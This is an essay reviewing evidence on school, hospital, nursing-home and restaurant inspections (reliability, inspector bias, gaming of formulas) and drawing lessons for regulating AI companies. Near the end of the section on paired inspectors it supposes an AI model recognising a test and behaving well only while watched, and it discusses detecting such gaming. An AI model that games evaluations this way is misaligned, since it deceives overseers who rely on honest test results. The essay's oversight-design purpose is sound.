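That ratio would be easy to game. A firm with assets of 150 and debts of 100 has a ratio of 1.5. If it uses 50 in cash to pay off half its debts the day before it draws up its accounts, the ratio rises to 2, although the firm is worth the same as before. The firms in Libby's study had no reason to do this, because no loan depended on the result.

In most of this research, too, the people being judged had no chance to game the formula. Patients had never heard of the scales used to score their symptoms, and Sarbin's students had earned their school grades before he put them into an equation. A formula's lead might shrink once people knew that it would decide their future. But on the figures for job performance, the experts would match the formula only if gaming cut the formula's correlation by more than a third and left theirs unchanged. Experts who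 read the same doctored accounts would presumably lose some accuracy too.

Field trials give some idea of how people respond to being assessed by judgement or by formula. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2022) randomly assigned each school in a chain of 234 private schools in Pakistan to one of three methods of setting teachers' pay rises. In the first group, every teacher got 5 per cent. In the second, a manager's rating determined a rise of between nothing and 10 per cent. The third had the same range but used a formula that compared pupils' test results with those of pupils who had started at the same level. Managers could weigh performance as they liked, but they listed between four and ten criteria beforehand.

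Both kinds of performance pay raised pupils' test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations more than the flat rise did. The formula's gains reflected real learning, since they were at least as large on questions from outside tests that teachers had no reason to prepare for. However, teachers under the formula spent five times as long on test preparation (though less than a minute in each 20-minute observation) and taught in a more negative atmosphere. Their pupils showed less love of learning and liked their schools less than the pupils of teachers whom managers rated. These side effects were small. On a combined measure of pupils' attitudes and social development, the two schemes differed by 0.05 standard deviations, and neither differed clearly from flat pay.

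The benefit of managers' ratings depended on the goals they set and on how good the managers were. Where managers had set goals that emphasised test scores, rating teachers on those goals also raised scores at the expense of pupils' wider development. Andrabi and Brown detected no benefit from ratings by the worst fifth of managers. Managers in the trial spent about a third of their working time overseeing staff, so they knew their teachers far better than a visiting inspector could. The trial is therefore better evidence for placing examiners inside an AI company for months than for sending them on a two-day visit.

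People also adapt to a human judge. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 3,785 junior civil servants in China, most of whom were hoping for a permanent post. Each had two supervisors. The researchers randomly chose which supervisor's evaluation would count, and told some of the civil servants but none of the supervisors. Among the civil servants who knew, the chosen supervisor's ratings were 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other's. These civil servants had put more effort into the tasks that the chosen supervisor set, and possibly some into flattery.

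When the civil servants did not know who would judge them, the gap disappeared. Their colleagues, whose opinions did not affect promotion, also rated their work higher, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. This supports the theoretical case for opacity, although the trial hid the judge's identity rather than the criteria. A regulator could similarly withhold from an AI company which of several inspectors will decide its grade. The trial did not compare the judges with a formula, because nobody had found a way to score such varied work. The main question remains open because neither team designed its trial to test whether a judge or a formula stays more accurate once people have adapted.

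### Ratings first, verdict last

If people are good at noticing things and poor at adding them up, an overseer can separate the two tasks. In structured judgement, examiners rate several aspects of a case separately and form an overall verdict only at the end. A study by Einhorn, which Dawes describes, suggests why the separate ratings are useful. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when a formula combined them.

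Separate ratings can also settle arguments about what matters. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents thought it was too destructive. Both sides called ballistics experts to argue for one bullet or another. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and had the experts rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the three ratings, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it. AI regulators could likewise decide for themselves how much usefulness or security matters, and ask technical experts only how a system performs on each.

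Employers have tested overall judgements made after several separate assessments. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which assessors combined several methods into one recommendation, and it found the recommendations useful. A formula may still do better with the same material. Kuncel and colleagues cite figures from assessment centres, where candidates complete a series of exercises. The assessors' overall ratings have a correlation of 0.37 with job performance, while a formula that combines ratings of separate qualities reaches 0.45. However, these figures come from different sets of studies, and the assessors may not have had the same information. None of this evidence isolates the benefit of making the overall judgement last. Accuracy also does not guarantee that a scheme will work in practice. The Care Quality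 Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, introduced a scoring system for its inspectors' findings and later abandoned it.

The best reason to leave the final verdict to a human is that a formula cannot account for a discovery nobody anticipated. Dawes's claim applies only when the expert and the formula use the same facts, and only to facts that someone can code. If an inspector learned that a company had deleted its safety logs, a form listing ten test results would have no place to record it. But allowing inspectors to override the formula makes inconsistency possible again, and Grove and Meehl are right that saying "we use both" does not resolve disagreements between the two. A regulator could decide in advance that inspectors may lower a computed grade, with written reasons, but never raise it. A company would then gain nothing by persuading inspectors to excuse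 a bad score, although it could still try to charm them into giving better ratings for the formula to use.

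## Whether two inspectors of the same place agree

A single expert can be inconsistent from one case to the next, but a company facing inspection also worries that the verdict may depend on which inspector comes. An inspectorate can measure this by sending two inspectors to the same place without letting them confer, but few have tried. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, explain that such studies are costly and disruptive, and that agencies fear giving defence lawyers proof that their verdicts are arbitrary.

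### Ofsted's double inspections

Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) reports on visits by pairs of Her Majesty's Inspectors (HMI) to 26 primary schools in the 2015/16 school year. All the schools had a "good" grade from their last full inspection and were due a short inspection, a one-day visit to check whether they still deserved it. Inspectors could reach one of three verdicts: the school was still good, it might now be outstanding, or they lacked evidence that it was still good. Either of the last two converted the visit into a full inspection. One inspector led the visit in the usual way while the other worked separately on the same day, and both emailed their verdicts to a regional office before comparing notes.

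Ofsted left two schools out of the results. At one, the lead inspector had gone through the school's data with the second inspector beforehand, and at the other a possible safeguarding problem ended the test early. In 22 of the remaining 24 schools, the inspectors chose the same outcome.

| Lead inspector's verdict | Second inspector: more evidence needed | Second inspector: still good | Second inspector: possibly outstanding | Total |
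|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence needed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Still good | 0 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Possibly outstanding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 2 | 24 |

Some of this agreement could be luck. Lead inspectors chose "still good" in 14 of the 24 schools and second inspectors in 13. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would still choose it in about 14/24 × 13/24 of schools, or 32 per cent. Doing the same for the other two outcomes and adding the results gives 45 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the inspectors achieved:

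κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.917 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) = 0.85.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ofsted gives a lower figure, 0.795, because it used a weighted version of kappa, which counts a disagreement between the two ends of the scale twice as heavily as one between neighbouring outcomes. Both figures are above the 0.7 that Ofsted had chosen as a sign of high agreement.

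The more serious disagreement was at a school where both inspectors had met the leaders together. The lead inspector thought the leadership might be outstanding, while the second inspector was not sure the school was still good. At the other school, the second inspector thought an outstanding grade was possible but had not toured the school with the headteacher or met the chair of governors, as the lead inspector had. Full inspections then rated both schools good. Being able to ask for more evidence probably prevented some mistakes, and AI inspectors could have the same option.

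Twenty-four schools are too few to give a precise figure. The inspectors agreed at 22 of them, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 per cent for the true rate of agreement. Ofsted had wanted about 80 schools and arranged visits to 54, but it lost 28 of them because headteachers opted out, regional offices cancelled the second inspector or the school turned out to be too large.

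It is also unclear how independent the inspectors were. In seven pilot visits, some inspectors misunderstood the purpose of the exercise and talked to each other frequently, and in two of those visits the pair recorded a single shared verdict. Ofsted then wrote stricter rules, but there were still lapses. Both inspectors attended the opening meeting with the headteacher, where the lead inspector asked the questions. At one school an observer saw the pair carry out activities together and discuss whether to convert the visit. At another the pair interviewed the governors together. At a third the pair discussed converting the visit, although the observer had reported that they followed the method correctly throughout. Of the pairs at the other 21 schools, 19 agreed, so the known lapses do not explain the result. But only four of the inspections had an observer. Ofsted takes the two disagreements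 as a sign that inspectors worked independently, which is reasonable for those two pairs but is weak evidence about the other 22.

Inspectors also noted which way they were leaning at up to three points during the day. At the first point, usually mid-morning, five of the 20 pairs in which both inspectors filled in the form disagreed. Ofsted thinks their views converged later because they saw more kinds of evidence. At one school, for example, the chair of governors gave the second inspector unconvincing answers about safeguarding in the morning, and the lead inspector developed similar concerns later after talking to pupils about bullying. That supports longer visits, although conversations between inspectors could also have caused the convergence.

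The result applies to experienced inspectors making a simple decision about schools that were already good. Some cases were easy, including one where the headteacher had already concluded that the school required improvement. Inspectors now grade at least six areas on a five-point scale, according to Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework*. Even if two inspectors agreed 92 per cent of the time on each of six areas, and disagreements in one area were unrelated to those in another, they would agree on all six at only about 60 per cent of schools. Schools Week's *Ofsted plans more shadow inspections to test consistency* describes the 2017 study as Ofsted's last published evaluation of how reliable its grades are.

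### Lessons and exercise books

Agreement on a final verdict can hide disagreement about the evidence behind it. In 1996, according to the think tank EDSK, Ofsted's own research found that pairs of inspectors who had watched the same lesson gave it different grades 33 per cent of the time. Ofsted's *How valid and reliable is the use of lesson observation* (2019) describes a larger test in 22 schools and 15 colleges. Two observers at a time, drawn from ten HMI and four Ofsted researchers, watched the same lesson for 15 to 30 minutes. They scored 18 aspects of it from 1 to 5 and gave overall scores for curriculum, teaching and behaviour. The 346 paired observations produced these kappas, which give part credit for near misses:

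| Where the lessons took place | Curriculum | Teaching | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Secondary schools | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Colleges | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Ofsted suggests that agreement was poor in colleges because they teach such different things. Good behaviour in a practical hairdressing class doesn't look like good behaviour in A-level French. Experience helped in schools, where two HMI reached 0.66 on curriculum, compared with 0.55 for an HMI and a researcher. In colleges, two HMI reached only 0.19 (Ofsted, *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by HMI and non-HMI pairs*, 2019), while mixed pairs reached 0.48, though they watched only 20 lessons. AI systems range from coding assistants to companion chatbots, so their inspectors may be in a position more like that of college inspectors.

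Observers also seemed to agree more with time and practice. In schools, the kappa for behaviour was 0.75 when observers stayed for more than 20 minutes and 0.55 when they left sooner. It was also higher in the afternoon than in the morning, perhaps because observers were getting used to the scoring system after only one day's training.

The observers also scored whole departments after watching several lessons. Agreement on teaching fell from 0.57 to 0.46 in secondary schools but rose slightly in primary schools. Inspectors could not agree on whether to average the scores for individual lessons or form an overall view. A fixed rule would have settled that, which is another reason to have inspectors report ratings and let a formula combine them.

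Inspectors agreed less when scoring exercise books. In Ofsted's *Workbook scrutiny* (2019), nine HMI scored pupils' work from three schools on four aspects, such as progress and practice. Richmond reports in *Ofsted's worrying reliability findings won't comfort heads who get 'the call'* that none of the four kappas across all the books was above 0.5. For secondary pupils' work alone, one was 0.59 but the other three were between 0.21 and 0.32. Yet all nine inspectors had felt confident about their scores in their own subjects. Ofsted concluded that the inspectors had rated the books reliably on three of the four aspects, although its lesson study, published the same month, treated a kappa of 0.6 as good. The inspectors worked in an office, where they could not ask teachers or pupils about the work, so they might agree more in a real inspection.

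Finch (2019), in *The nuance of reliability studies*, explains that inspectors do not use these scoring scales in real inspections. Ofsted's deputy research director, Daniel Muijs, gives a reason in Schools Week's *Ofsted inspectors without subject expertise make less reliable judgements*, warning that relying only on such scales could lead to "standardization and potential gaming". Terry Pearson, a critic of Ofsted's research, commented on Finch's article that, because real inspections do not use the scales, the results cannot predict how consistent those inspections will be. Ofsted also left its part-time contracted inspectors out of all these studies, although by Richmond's count they outnumbered HMI nine to one at the time. Richmond takes the lower scores of the mixed pairs as evidence about contractors, but those pairs matched HMI with Ofsted's researchers.

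### Ratings of English hospitals

Even inspectors who read the same words may judge them differently. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, tested this on 286 people who had recently taken part in hospital inspections for the CQC, which was piloting a new system. Each person rated ten short extracts from inspection reports on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and decided which of five areas each extract belonged to: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership.

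Boyd and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle any number of raters. For individual inspectors, alpha was about 0.79 on the ratings and 0.34 on the areas. When they combined the answers into simulated groups of five that decided by majority vote, alpha rose to 0.85 and 0.55. The mix of professions in a group made almost no difference.

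Inspectors sometimes chose different ratings despite the high figure for agreement on ratings. For one extract, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good". Alpha counts a difference between adjacent ratings as a small disagreement, but a hospital might not. The low figure for areas reflects real overlaps between them. One inspector pointed out that a lack of translators makes care less safe, while providing them is a way of responding to patients' needs. An AI regulator that graded honesty and security separately would have a similar problem with a model that concealed a security fault, and would need to tell its inspectors which grade the fault should affect.

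Interviews revealed disagreements that clearer definitions might not remove. One hospital department had had three "never events" (serious mistakes that should never happen) within six months. One member of the inspection team asked how anyone could call the department good. Another thought its measures to prevent a repeat were the best they had ever seen. CQC policy was to rate the present quality of care, but some inspectors also gave credit for improvement. Inspectors of AI would have to make the same choice about a company that had responded well to a serious accident.

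The extracts test only how inspectors interpret evidence. In a real inspection, inspectors may find different evidence, which would reduce agreement, but they also discuss what they find, which may increase agreement. A typical hospital inspection produced 40 ratings, which the CQC combined into higher-level ratings. Boyd and colleagues warn that even very reliable inspectors might get one or two of the 40 wrong, and that the rule for combining them was arguably too sensitive to such errors.

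### Thirty-one standards for Australian nursing homes

Braithwaite and Braithwaite came to believe that Australian inspectors applied their country's 31 nursing-home standards more consistently than American inspectors applied hundreds of detailed rules. Australia introduced its standards in 1987, and some were as vague as a requirement for a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected more precise standards to reduce disagreement between inspectors, and had been embarrassed by the Australian ones.

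Braithwaite and Braithwaite tested the standards in 50 nursing homes in New South Wales and Victoria. While the usual team of two or three inspectors visited a home, an experienced nurse inspected it separately. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before seeing the other's ratings. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after comparing notes. For the sum of each home's ratings, the reliability coefficient was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards. Their disagreements came as often from different information as from different interpretations.

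Easy cases do not explain these results. The nurses had instructions to prefer homes with problems, and the homes they chose met an average of 18 standards, compared with 23 for homes generally. Inspectors agreed about failures as readily as successes. However, a coefficient for total scores is not comparable with a kappa for single decisions, because two inspectors can both find that a home meets 20 standards while disagreeing about which 20.

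In the American studies, two teams had inspected the same homes and listed the deficiencies they found.

| American homes | Time between the two visits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in a Wisconsin project | About a month | Both teams listed 8% of the deficiencies |
| 21 in Tennessee | One day | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| 13 in New York and Massachusetts | None | Both teams listed 58% of the deficiencies |

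Homes might have corrected some faults between visits, but the second teams in Wisconsin and Tennessee found many more faults than the first.

These percentages make the difference between the countries look larger than it is, because they leave out the rules that both teams thought a home had met. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each finds 20 breaches, five of them the same. They agree on only 14 per cent of the 35 breaches that either team found. But they also agree that the home complied with the other 465 rules, so they agree on 94 per cent of the rules overall. Kappa is 0.22, so the teams are inconsistent, though much less so than the 14 per cent figure makes them look. Braithwaite and Braithwaite don't report kappas for the American studies.

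A comparison within the United States avoids some of these problems. In an early trial in Wisconsin, pairs of nursing-home professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, and the reliability of their ratings was 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this scale correlated at only 0.12 with the number of breaches government inspectors had recorded under the official rules.

### Why more rules can mean less agreement

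Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed 59 nursing home inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards, and with state rules added, most inspectors there had over a thousand to check. They could not keep so many in mind, so they formed an impression of what was wrong with a home and looked for a rule to cite. Depending on how hard they looked, they might cite the same problem once, several times or not at all. They ticked the remaining rules as met without discussing them. One inspector said they used about 10 per cent of the state's rules repeatedly and most of them never. What they cited also depended on who was in the team, since nurses tended to cite nursing faults and pharmacists faults with medicines.

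An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards in turn, list the good and bad evidence for each, and collect more if needed. It then had to explain every rating to the home's managers. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call the difference a reliability paradox, because making each part of a body of rules more precise can make the whole less consistent. The American experience suggests that a very long list of yes-or-no questions can make inspections both less reliable and less valid. Finch assumes that a standard list would make them more reliable but less valid, which may be true of a short one.

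Instructions about how to collect evidence also caused problems. In New York, inspectors were supposed to decide from a resident's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector instead watched staff caring for the resident and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators treated this as a mistake because the inspector hadn't followed the protocol. Managers could also prepare for a known protocol, for example by wheeling sleeping residents into activities that inspectors would count.

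Until 1990, American inspectors also had to choose residents at random. Braithwaite and Braithwaite repeatedly saw them cheat. Some included a resident who had complained of mistreatment, while others saved time by choosing one person with several of the conditions they had to check. An AI inspectorate that chooses its tests at random so that companies can't predict them should therefore not let its inspectors make the selection. It could have software choose the tests and let inspectors add anything they find suspicious.

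Inspectors also seem to agree more easily about other people's opinions than about their own. For example, they may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether residents like it. American rules specified the food's temperature instead, and managers could prepare the records before inspectors arrived.

One weakness of the Australian study is that the nurse worked alone, while the inspectors worked as a team. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected this to reduce agreement because one person is more likely to miss something, and the nurses did admit to missing evidence more often than the teams did. A more serious problem is that each comparison took place within one state, and the Braithwaites' fieldwork suggested that inspectors from different states were much less consistent. Australian and American inspections also differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much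 the number of rules contributed to any difference in reliability, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that American inspections might not be less reliable.

A short list does not guarantee agreement either. In a Dutch study cited by Boyd and colleagues, nursing-home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria. The Australian standards may have worked partly because people had learned to interpret them in the same way. Industry, unions and consumer groups had helped write them, and 93 per cent of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they gave the same rating as the inspectors 92 per cent of the time on average. A new AI regulator would need years to build the same understanding, even though it could quickly write a list just as short.

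### When both inspectors are wrong

Braithwaite and Braithwaite distinguish agreement from accuracy with the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. They acknowledge that their own result may partly reflect "shallow digging". To check that residents controlled their own money, Australian inspectors asked the person in charge of the accounts how the system worked, looked at the paperwork and talked to residents and visitors. Two inspectors who did this would usually agree. If one also audited the accounts and found fraud, they would disagree, but the inspection would be more accurate. Australian inspectors also consistently missed mistakes in giving out medicines, while American inspectors, who had to check for these systematically, often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. AI inspectors therefore have good reason to keep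 some fixed tests for dangers they might not notice otherwise.

Two observers can also share a misleading impression. In Ofsted's lesson study, scores for teaching and curriculum rose and fell together so closely that Ofsted suspected a halo effect, in which a good opinion of one thing improves people's opinion of another. If a confident teacher impresses both observers, they may both overrate the curriculum and still agree. They may also share a bias. Schools Week cites research in which primary schools' grades varied with the lead inspector's sex. The accuracy of hospital ratings is also in doubt. *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes* (2025) found no association between the CQC's ratings of maternity units and how mothers and babies fared.

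None of these studies tested whether inspectors were hard to fool. The two HMI in Ofsted's 2017 study visited on the same day, after the same notice, and heard the headteacher's account together. A school that hid its weaknesses that day would have hidden them from both. Ofsted had considered separate days but feared that the school would be better rehearsed for the second visit. Two people questioning an AI model might likewise agree that it was safe because it had recognised the test and behaved well for both. To detect such gaming, an inspectorate would have to vary the conditions, for instance by sending the second inspector when the company expects nobody, and investigate when the two verdicts differ.

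## What inspection records show about bias and accuracy

Inspectorates rarely arrange paired visits, but they keep a record of every verdict. Researchers can use these records to check whether some kinds of inspector are harsher than others, and whether places with good grades turn out to be good. But inspectorates don't usually assign inspectors at random, so an inspector who gives low grades may be visiting worse places.

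### Who leads the inspection

Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023), in *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, examined more than 30,000 Ofsted inspections from 2011 to 2019. Ofsted's public data did not name the inspectors, so they took the names from published reports and a website that tracks inspections, and inferred each lead inspector's sex from the first name. They checked 300 inspections by hand and found that they had identified the right lead inspector in 97 per cent, according to the University of Southampton's *FAQs for Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*.

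At the time, Ofsted gave each school a single overall grade. Women led 11,056 of the 22,754 full inspections of primary schools and gave one of the two lowest grades in 36.4 per cent of them. Men did so in 33.1 per cent of theirs. If women had graded as men did, about 365 fewer schools would have received a low grade. The difference appeared in every type of inspection and among both HMI and contracted inspectors, and it did not change when the researchers allowed for the schools' backgrounds. Schools Week reports in *Female Ofsted inspectors hand out harsher grades, study suggests* that short inspections of primary schools had a negative outcome in 12.1 per cent of cases when led by women and 9.6 per cent when led by men. Secondary schools showed no clear difference, but there were only about 5,000 inspections to compare.

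HMI and contracted inspectors differed by more, although they also visited different schools.

| Primary schools | Led by HMI | Led by contracted inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Received one of the two lowest grades | 44% | 32% |
| Had been inadequate at the last inspection | 14% | 2% |
| Had been outstanding at the last inspection | 13% | 7% |
| Were in the lowest fifth for mathematics at age 11 | 31% | 22% |

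Even the outstanding schools may have been hard cases. For most of this period Ofsted exempted them from routine inspection and visited only if someone complained or its own checks raised a concern. According to FFT Education Datalab, an education research group, the gap shrank but remained sizeable when Bokhove and colleagues allowed for examination results, absence, the previous grade and the type of inspection. The researchers think HMI really are harsher, but by somewhat less than their estimates suggest, because they could not allow for everything Ofsted knew when it chose an inspector, such as a parent's complaint about safeguarding.

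Inspectors' characteristics can together make a large difference to the grades they give. FFT Education Datalab's *What is the joint impact of all the characteristics of Ofsted inspectors* (2023) compares two hypothetical inspectors visiting similar primary schools. A female HMI working with one colleague has a 49 per cent chance of giving one of the two lowest grades, compared with 32 per cent for a male contracted inspector working alone. For the lowest grade alone, the figures are 13 and 3 per cent. These are the harshest and most lenient combinations, so most pairs of inspectors would differ by less. Part of the gap also comes from team size, and Ofsted may send larger teams where it expects problems.

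Bokhove and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because inspectors may hold different professional opinions in good faith. The distinction matters little to a school whose grade depends on which inspector comes. Ofsted responded that human judgement always involves a "small unavoidable element of variability". The gap between women and men is fairly small, but a fourfold difference in the chance of the lowest grade would not be small, even if half of it arose because different inspectors were sent to different schools. Ofsted's paired inspections could not have detected the gap between HMI and contractors, because HMI filled both roles.

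The figures don't show who was right. HMI may be too severe, or contractors may be too kind to schools like the ones they work in. *How reliable are Ofsted inspections?* (Bokhove, 2023) reports that neither an inspector's experience nor working outside their home region made a difference. However, *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* cites another study by the same researchers, in which schools that employed an Ofsted inspector tended to get better grades. Inspectors might favour such schools, good schools might be more likely to employ people Ofsted wants, or schools might learn from the inspectors they employ how to present themselves. An AI regulator that borrowed part-time inspectors from AI companies would have the same problem.

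Comparing groups also misses most of the differences between individuals. Two female HMI might disagree with each other more often than the average female and male inspector do. But measuring one inspector's severity takes many cases, and the 983 lead inspectors of primary schools led only about 23 full inspections each. An inspector who would give low grades to 34 per cent of schools in the long run could, by luck alone, give them to anywhere from about 15 to 53 per cent of 23 schools. There are far fewer leading AI companies than English primary schools, so an AI inspectorate could not learn much about its inspectors from their verdicts. It would have to ask them all to judge the same practice cases.

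The researchers found no clear difference between women and men in secondary schools. They suggest one reason is that Ofsted had more examination data on those schools, which left less room for judgement. Other possible reasons are the larger teams on secondary inspections and the small sample.

### The order of an inspector's day

The same inspector can also be stricter at one visit than at the next. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. The inspectors worked alone and often visited several restaurants or other food businesses in a day. They had limited control over the order of visits, because their departments told them to put the businesses with the earliest due dates first and to group nearby ones together.

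Inspectors recorded 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, so by the fourth they were recording about 9 per cent fewer than at the first. They also recorded 5.07 per cent fewer when a visit was likely to run past the time they usually finished work. Each violation at one business increased the number they recorded at the next by 1.51 per cent, so an inspector would record about 16 per cent more after a kitchen with ten violations than after one with none.

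Ibanez and Toffel checked whether the decline in violations found over the day arose because inspectors left cleaner businesses until later, and found that it did not. They assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never invent them, since each one needs evidence. If so, the extra violations inspectors record after visiting a dirty kitchen are real ones they would otherwise have missed. In the published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, they estimate that inspectors would find 11 per cent more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the effect of earlier bad results doubled. Their online supplement puts the increase at about one extra violation in every four inspections. This wouldn't change most verdicts, but it could change the verdict on a business close to the limit.

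These inspectors had little to gain from leniency except finishing work earlier, whereas some auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Unlike an automated benchmark, people who spend a day reading an AI model's transcripts for signs of deception probably get tired, especially if most of the transcripts contain none. A company that could choose its appointment would benefit most from the last one of the day, so an AI inspectorate should set the order itself and limit how much each examiner has to read.

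### Do grades add anything to test scores?

Inspectors could differ in severity and still, on the whole, give better grades to better schools. *The School Inspector Calls* (Hussain, 2013) tested whether Ofsted's grades contained information that parents could not get from published test scores. The grades then were outstanding, good, satisfactory and fail. Inspectors gave test scores a lot of weight. If a school fell ten percentage points in the national ranking, its chance of failing its next inspection rose by about three percentage points. But about a quarter of the schools in the bottom quarter for test scores still got one of the two best grades, so inspectors didn't simply copy the ranking.

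To measure school quality using information the inspectors had not seen, Hussain used a national survey of 14-year-olds and their parents. The pupils said how likely their teachers were to keep order, make them work to their full capacity, set homework and mark it. The parents rated discipline, their child's progress and the interest that teachers took in the child. Hussain compared schools in the same local authority that had similar test rankings and shares of poor pupils. The comparison also allowed for pupils' earlier results, their families' circumstances and the school's previous inspection grade.

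Among these otherwise similar schools, a grade two steps higher (outstanding instead of satisfactory, for example) was associated with pupils' reports that were 0.21 standard deviations better and parents' satisfaction that was 0.17 standard deviations higher. A test ranking 50 percentage points higher was associated with pupils' reports that were 0.15 standard deviations better, but it had no clear association with parents' satisfaction once Hussain took the inspection grade into account. Inspectors had therefore noticed something about these schools that the test scores did not measure.

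They may have done so partly by asking pupils and parents, whom they talk to during a visit. The result is still useful, but an inspector who never met the people affected would probably learn less. An AI regulator could run a similar test of its own inspectors by comparing AI systems with similar benchmark scores and checking whether those the inspectors graded higher caused their users fewer problems.

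### What happened after a school failed

Test scores often rise after a school fails an inspection, but the inspection may not be the cause. Schools are more likely to fail after an unusually bad year, and their scores would probably recover anyway. Hussain used the school calendar to separate the effect of inspection from this recovery. Primary schools gave national tests to 11-year-olds in the second week of May, and the results came out in mid-July. Schools that failed between September and November had time to improve before the tests, while those that failed between mid-May and mid-July had already given them. Inspectors of the later group had not yet seen that year's results, so both groups failed on the basis of the previous school year's results, and any natural recovery should show up in both.

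Schools that failed inspection early and those that failed later had similar pupils and similar earlier results. Scores in the early group were 0.12 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English. Hussain equates this with a third to a half of a year's teaching, gained in eight months at most.

Schools under this much pressure had a strong incentive to game the tests, so Hussain looked for signs that they had. If schools had kept weak pupils out of the tests, the gains should have shrunk after an adjustment for the kinds of pupils tested, but they barely changed. Schools also did not seem to have concentrated on pupils near the official pass level, since the pupils who had been weakest at age seven gained most.

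| Pupils' results at age seven | Gain in mathematics | Gain in English |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle two quarters | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Highest quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In an earlier summary of the research, Hussain more cautiously called the evidence on targeting mixed, though no group of pupils seemed to have lost out. The remaining evidence was whether the gains lasted, since the effects of drilling for a test tend to wear off. Three years later, when the pupils were 14 and at other schools, their scores were still 0.05 standard deviations higher. About half the gain had gone, but test gains often fade even when nobody has a reason to inflate them.

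In the journal version, *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (2015), Hussain calls the contrast with systems based purely on tests "striking" and suggests that oversight by inspectors may explain it. This is plausible, because a school that drilled its pupils for the May tests would expect inspectors to return and sit in on lessons. However, Hussain compared schools that failed early with schools that failed late, and both groups had inspectors, so the contrast relies on findings about gaming from other places, where much else was different. A school that failed badly could also get new leaders and more money, which might have raised scores even without the inspectors' scrutiny.

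Hussain also looked only for gaming of the tests, so the results don't show whether schools tried to look better than usual for the inspectors themselves. But they suggest that a score may be safer to use when inspectors will also visit and can see how people achieved it. For AI, that would mean letting inspectors look at a company's training data and methods as well as its benchmark results.

Other research on failed schools is mixed. *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* cites Allen and Burgess, who found in 2012 that schools that narrowly failed improved slightly more than those that narrowly passed. It also cites work from 2022 in which a bad grade could start a decline, as better-off families avoided the school and teachers left.

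### A grade several years later

Parents choosing a secondary school need to know what it will be like when their child attends. In *How useful are Ofsted inspection judgements for informing secondary school choice?* (2023), Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims considered parents who applied in October 2013 for a September 2014 start, and followed 2,538 schools to see how pupils did between 2014 and 2018. FFT Education Datalab's *Are Ofsted inspections helpful for choosing secondary schools?* (2023) reports that the latest inspection was on average 1,040 days (nearly three years) old by the time the child started. Half the schools had changed headteacher since their inspection.

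Pupils at schools with higher inspection grades went on to get better examination results. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier attainment and poverty. When they also allowed for the examination results that parents could already see in 2013, they could not detect any difference between schools graded good, requires improvement or inadequate. Only outstanding schools did better, by 0.1 standard deviations, and only if the inspection was less than five years old. Parents' later satisfaction did not vary with the grade, and their reports of behaviour did not differ between the three lower grades.

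The University of York's *Study casts doubt on usefulness of Ofsted ratings* (2020) reported that Ofsted's ratings accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in pupils' achievement at 16. This is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems, because achievement varies greatly among pupils at the same school, and a single grade for the whole school cannot explain any of that variation, however accurate it is.

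The findings on school choice and Hussain's findings can both be true, although they appear to conflict. The most likely explanation is that schools change after an inspection. Suppose a grade has a correlation of 0.6 with a school's quality on the day of the inspection, and quality in one year has a correlation of 0.8 with quality the next. If each year's quality depends only on the year before, the correlation between the grade and the school's quality three years later is 0.6 × 0.8³, or 0.31. Consistent with this explanation, Bokhove and colleagues found a stronger relationship between grades and pupils' progress when the inspection was less than two years old.

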